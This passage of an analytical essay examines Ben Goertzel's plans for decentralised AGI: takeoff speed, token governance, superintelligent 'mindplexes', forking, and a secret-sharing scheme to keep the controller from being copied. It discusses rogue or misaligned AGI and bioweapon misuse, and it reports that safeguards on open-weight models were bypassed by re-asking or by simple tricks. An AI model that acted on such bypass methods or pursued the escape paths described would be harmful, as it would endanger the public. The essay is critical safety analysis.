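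The episode supports the case for openness, since an outsider found something the system had not detected about itself. It gives less support to decentralised ownership, because Amodei's embedded evaluators would also be outsiders. A single company could run Hyperon and let the public read the system's reasoning, and a network with thousands of owners could run models that none of them understood.

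### How suddenly will it improve?

In his essay, Goertzel declines to predict the speed of takeoff but argues that improvements people can follow are safer at any speed. He plans to add one mechanism at a time to a group of OmegaClaw agents, compare the result with the previous version, and keep the change only if it helps. Early OmegaClaw agents sometimes rewrote their own code so badly that they stopped working, and the team now has them test changes on a clone first.

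The larger plan is at an early stage. When Goertzel described it in summer 2026, his team did not yet have the set of tests it would need. He hypothesises that each round will make the next one easier, but says this "remains to be demonstrated". He also expects that many components will occasionally start working together and produce a jump in ability, which could surprise people who had tested the components one by one.

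He gave Shapira a much faster forecast. He expects AGI to make a massive leap within six to twelve months of reaching human level. It might use its hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently just by rewriting its software. He allows that much time only because the AGI may be cautious about altering itself; otherwise, the leap might take a week. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI.

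If Goertzel's forecast is right, careful testing would be hard to sustain, because a network whose members examined and voted on each change would be competing with companies and armies that did neither. Unless the network was far ahead, its members would feel the same pressure to rush that he fears between rival governments.

### Who would govern it?

Goertzel argues that companies put making money for shareholders ahead of human welfare, and that states put preserving their own dominance ahead of it. He thinks a decentralised network would pursue the goals of "some blend of its participants", which would be closer to the general good.

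The blend depends on who takes part and how much influence each has. Goertzel admits that the richest participants distort open projects and that very large token holders, or "whales", could take control of a system where voting power depends on token holdings. He calls this a "live, unsolved engineering problem". The Ocean dispute had already shown how much power founders and foundations could keep.

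As remedies, Goertzel proposes weighting votes by reputation and setting constitutional limits on what the network can do. Constitutional limits could help if the largest holders were unable to change them. Reputation is harder to rely on, because the formula that SingularityNET's researchers tested for its marketplace did not consistently reduce fraud, and people would have far more to gain from faking influence over an AGI than from faking reviews of a translation service.

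Goertzel worries in the same essay that subsistence farmers in places like the Central African Republic may lose out while richer countries adapt to AGI. Most of them would own no tokens and so have no say in the network. OpenAI's proposal to let democratic governments decide the pace of AI is better in this respect, because a poor citizen's vote counts as much as a billionaire's, but it does nothing for people outside democracies.

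### Would many superhuman AIs stay in balance?

Goertzel told Shapira that he was closer to "d/acc" than to "e/acc". E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible. Supporters of d/acc want to speed up technology that spreads power or protects people, and the "d" can stand for decentralised, defensive or democratic. Shapira likes the aim but asked how a world full of superhuman AIs with different owners would stay in balance.

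Goertzel's answer is a "mindplex", a network of AIs that is more unified than a human society but less so than a single mind. Its members could exchange parts of their minds directly, which would be faster than talking. He expects them to cooperate because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them. Shapira objected that they would all live in the same world, where one agent's success could mean another's failure. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe" and said that a superintelligence would probably not care about goals and resources the way we do.

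He may be right about that, but he also says that nobody can know what a society of superintelligences would be like and accepts that a mindplex could be malevolent. AIs could cooperate well with one another and still treat people badly.

The mindplex also comes too late to address the main worry. Goertzel expects it to emerge after superintelligence, but he thinks the worst danger comes earlier, when an AI is more likely to go rogue. Until the mindplex emerges, he relies on a network whose members watch for attacks and repair the damage, which works only if defenders can keep up.

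The values of the first AGIs therefore matter a great deal. Goertzel has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it rewrote itself, but he concedes that he hasn't managed to convince himself that a badly motivated AI would become kind. He also concedes that he can't prove an AGI at roughly human level would keep its goals. An early AGI would have to predict the effects of a change much more roughly than a superintelligence, which could simulate them first.

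Both concessions apply to the period he fears most, and having many builders makes them more troubling. If 100 groups independently build AGIs, and each has a 1% chance of getting its AGI's values badly wrong, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single builder. Goertzel could answer that the other 99 AGIs might contain the bad one, whereas nobody could contain a bad AGI that was already in sole control. Having other AGIs is a real advantage if a hostile one needs a long time to do serious harm, but it helps much less if the hostile AGI can quickly design and release a deadly virus.

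The concessions also weaken Goertzel's criticism of Hinton. He thought affection was too hard to rely on, but he made a similar proposal to Shapira, saying that compassion should be among an AGI's highest goals and that people should raise it to be loving, much as he raised his own children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who visited Goertzel's company in 2000 to urge it to consider stopping its work on AGI, thinks shared ownership would not save us. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone, whoever builds it. Developers grow these systems through training and cannot precisely choose the systems' goals, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have little reason to spare us.

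In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel replies that AGI will grow out of human culture and that intelligence and compassion tend to go together. He says mammals, for example, are smarter and more caring than reptiles. This is weak evidence, because mammals evolved to care for their young and AI did not. His better argument is that Hyperon differs from today's AI, so the book's warning might not apply to it. But that argument doesn't work for OmegaClaw while it contains an ordinary language model.

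### Should everyone go faster?

Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that could speed up or slow down every AI developer equally. Goertzel said he would prefer a better dial, since it matters who builds AGI and how. But he would use this one to speed everyone up, saying, "I think I can get there before these guys anyway."

His safety argument doesn't support going faster. If he would reach AGI first at double speed, he would also reach it first at the present speed or half of it, because changing the overall speed doesn't change the order. Slowing down would give him more time to study whether early AGI can keep its goals and to work out how the network should govern itself. He has other serious reasons for hurrying, including the diseases AGI might cure and the danger that people will destroy themselves with other weapons first, but Anthropic and OpenAI could use the same reasons to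 justify their own speed.

There is also little evidence that Goertzel would be the first to build AGI, since his most advanced agents depend on standard language models. And his confidence brings him close to a view he criticises OpenAI for holding, that the world will be safer if the right developer wins.

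## Could someone copy a decentralised AGI and misuse it?

Goertzel gives away nearly all his software, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it for their own purposes. Programmers call this forking. Of the seven conditions, Goertzel calls forkability "the crux". Even excellent voting rules and constitutional limits on a decentralised AGI would not bind a copy that somebody ran in private.

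Open-weight models already have this problem. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't monitor how people use it, ban anyone or take it back. Some attackers won't need to retrain it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got round this by asking again a few times.

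Goertzel agrees that open weights are trivially easy to fork. He proposes building AGI as a network whose ability depends on many live parts, so that a thief could copy the code "but not the living network".

### What would a copy lack?

A copy would start without the network's other agents to hire, its records of who has behaved well, or the shared knowledge its members keep adding to. It would also miss any later additions to these. Goertzel expects the original to learn faster as more people join, and the copy to fall further behind. He calls this advantage a "soft moat".

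Businesses rely on similar advantages. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that a software firm may give its program away to sell consulting, and that copying an idea takes time even when the idea is public. The argument is plausible for a large and busy network, but SingularityNET's marketplace seems to have little trade, so a copy made now wouldn't lack much. A copier could also keep taking any new knowledge the network made public.

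Goertzel concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it. His plans would make this easier, because if Hyperon can run on ordinary servers, a state wouldn't need a giant data centre to build a rival network and could order its companies and universities to join.

### Splitting up the dangerous part

Goertzel later thought of a stronger barrier, which he calls "cryptographic laterality" in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026). The aim is to make the whole network far more capable than an AI must be to pose a danger, while ensuring that anything a thief could steal stays below that level.

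Goertzel most wants to protect Hyperon's inference control, which chooses the next step in a chain of reasoning. A logical system usually has a huge number of possible next steps, and most of them lead nowhere. Hyperon would learn to choose by reasoning slowly at first, noting which patterns of steps worked and using them to guide the next round. It would then combine what it had learned in biology, finance and other fields into general rules. A copy that had learned from only one field should be less clever.

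To stop people from copying the general rules, Goertzel would divide them among many machines by secret sharing. A small example shows how this works. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any three of five machines should be able to recover it. The person sharing the secret picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and writes:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x² (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 12 becomes 1. Machine 1 receives f(1), machine 2 receives f(2), and so on. The five shares are 1, 1, 7, 8 and 4. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and for the first three machines the calculation is:

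secret = 3 × share 1 − 3 × share 2 + share 3 = 3 − 3 + 7 = 7

The shares on two machines reveal nothing about the secret. Machines 1 and 2 both have a share of 1, and these cancel out, so the secret equals machine 3's share, which could be any number from 0 to 10.

In Goertzel's scheme the machines calculate with the shares without ever reassembling the secret, a technique called secure multiparty computation. Suppose the first three machines also hold 4, 8 and 3 as shares of a second secret, 2. Each machine adds its own two shares, which gives 5, 9 and 10. The same formula then gives 15 − 27 + 10 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. This is the sum of the two secrets, computed without revealing the 7 or the 2 to any of the machines. Multiplication is harder because the machines have to exchange messages, so complicated calculations are slow.

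The machines would keep the rules for choosing steps secret and reveal only the next step, such as fetching a certain fact, sending a question to another machine or refusing the task. To limit the extra computation, Goertzel would do most of the reasoning and pattern-finding in the ordinary way and protect only the part that chooses steps. But the network would also have to learn the valuable rules in shared form. Otherwise, the machine that discovered a rule would have a readable copy of it.

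### Essential laterality and its cost

Splitting the rules across machines gives little protection if a thief can reach the same conclusions with one machine's knowledge. A chain of reasoning may pass through twenty machines but depend on only one. Goertzel therefore wants "essential laterality", meaning that the reasoning fails when enough of the right machines are missing.

By his definition, a conclusion has essential laterality of at least k if hiding any set of fewer than k of its essential participants makes the system unlikely to reproduce it. Taken literally, this means that for any k above 1, losing a single essential machine would break the reasoning, so the network would be hard to copy but very easy to disrupt. He probably means that a thief with fewer than k of the essential participants can't reproduce the conclusion. That version allows for spares. In the example, two of the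 five machines can fail and the other three can carry on. But spares also help thieves, because a thief needs only three of the machines.

Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the AI much less capable. Suppose the best known way of choosing steps solves 90% of a set of hard problems, and the designers are willing to lose up to 3 percentage points (ε in Goertzel's notation). They then pick the method that is hardest to copy among those that solve at least 87%.

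The guarantee is correct, but it doesn't show that any of the qualifying methods is hard enough to copy. If every method that is hard enough to copy solves only 60%, the designers must give up 30 percentage points or accept a system that people can fork. Goertzel thinks a good method should exist because there are many ways to be smart. He may be right, but he offers no measurements to support this.

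Nobody appears to have built or tested cryptographic laterality. Goertzel has written a draft paper and says he is "just getting started" on the mathematics, and ASI:Chain, which would run the scheme, is still in development. The underlying cryptography is better established. *Giskard* (2026), for example, uses secret sharing to combine what many machines have learned, and its security proofs assume a limit on the number of dishonest members in each committee. Combining these results is much simpler than steering an AGI.

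### How the protection could fail

Goertzel calls imitation "the real remaining attack". An attacker who can't steal the controller could record the steps it chooses over a long period and train another AI to choose the same ones. To counter this, Goertzel would limit how many questions people can ask, look for suspicious patterns, plant test tasks and make the controller's choices depend on changing conditions. These measures would probably slow down anyone trying to imitate the whole controller, but an attacker may need to imitate only a small part of it, such as the part that is good at biology.

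Someone could also use fake identities to run three of the five machines in the example and recover the secret alone. Goertzel would rely on identity checks and reputation to prevent this, although reputation had mixed results in SingularityNET's marketplace simulation.

Carelessness could be just as damaging. Goertzel warns that one debugging log containing the controller in readable form "can quietly destroy the entire story". The bridge theft of September 2026 makes his warning easy to believe. Storing five shares on five machines gives no protection if one administrator's password opens all of them.

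The protection would also be weakest before the network had built up much protected knowledge. Someone could copy the early system and improve it in private, where later safeguards wouldn't apply. Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period starts with the first human-level AGI, so the scheme would have to be working long before then.

Finally, cryptography can't stop an authorised group from asking for something terrible. Goertzel proposes requiring wider agreement as the stakes rise. A simple question would need no permission, but one that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need approval from enough reputable machines in each field, as well as from independent validators and a governance group.

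This is sensible, but it means a committee decides who may use the AGI's most powerful abilities. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Goertzel's committee would have more members and keep records of its decisions, but a vaccine researcher it turned away would still have no access and could not simply fork the system to continue their work.

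The secrecy also makes the AGI harder to inspect. Goertzel argues for Hyperon partly on the grounds that people could read its reasoning, but under this plan nobody could read the rules that steer it. He proposes proofs that disclose selected facts about the hidden layer. These might confirm that the controller had followed an approved rule, but outsiders still couldn't search the layer for faults nobody had thought to look for.

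### Could defenders keep up?

Some copies may escape despite all this, so it matters how much harm a weaker AI could do. Goertzel says members who spot attacks and share repairs would act like an immune system, but he concedes that they could not undo the release of a pathogen. He writes that a group with an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network might be able to kill most of humanity with a bioweapon while hiding in a bunker for a month.

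A copy can be dangerous even if it is much less capable than the network, which is a serious problem for Goertzel's argument about the network's lead. Suppose the network scores 100 on some scale of ability and designing a pathogen takes a score of 10. A copy that scores 20 is dangerous, and it remains dangerous when the network reaches 1,000, unless the network's extra ability produces a defence in time.

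Goertzel replies that secrecy inside companies wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. He makes exceptions for a world under total surveillance and for one where AGI needs enormous data centres and nobody can make it run on less hardware. He is right that secrets leak, but a leak that takes months gives defenders more time than an immediate release would.

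The best evidence on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones comes from cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models for the research group Epoch AI that October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored 160 on their index of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The best closed models had since reached 171. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI had earlier put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the previous version, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

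Defenders can use that time to find vulnerabilities. Those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. GLM-5.3, released later, has comparable hacking skills, and simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, which published these results, has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

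Sharing fixes openly also carries a risk, because attackers can use them to find the weaknesses being fixed. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Goertzel's network would face the same problem, so it would have to install fixes almost as soon as it published them.

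Harm has so far been less than some people feared. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted to being "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack; to exploit the Firefox flaw, for instance, a hacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website. His evidence counts against the more extreme warnings, but it doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless, because defenders had months to prepare for GLM-5.3.

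Biological misuse is harder to defend against than hacking, because six months is long enough to repair a lot of software but may not be long enough to develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. An evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields. The model refused none of the risky tasks in either.

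### The wider argument over open release

Supporters of open release think closed AI is more dangerous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects proprietary systems to control much of what people read and see. He considers that danger "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open systems. People can also run an open model without sending their data to a company, adapt it to their own work and keep using it without worrying that someone will withdraw it. AISI's own safety researchers use open weights for some of their studies.

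Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the argument is already over, at least for hacking, and agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. This is a good reason to strengthen defences against today's models, but it does little to justify releasing a much more capable one, which would give attackers abilities they don't have now. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the European Union's AI Act deals with open models.

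Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term and was more worried about what would happen when advanced AI was close. If everyone has the same code and scientific ideas, the leading developers will be nearly level, and one that stops for a safety test may lose the race. But he thought openness could make it less likely that a small group would monopolise AI's benefits.

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others, a choice that *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) also discusses. Bostrom favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, neither of which requires giving them an AGI they can copy. Goertzel's scheme is partly closed, because it keeps the controller secret. But he would still publish the code and the scientific ideas, and Bostrom feared that these kinds of openness would intensify an AI race.
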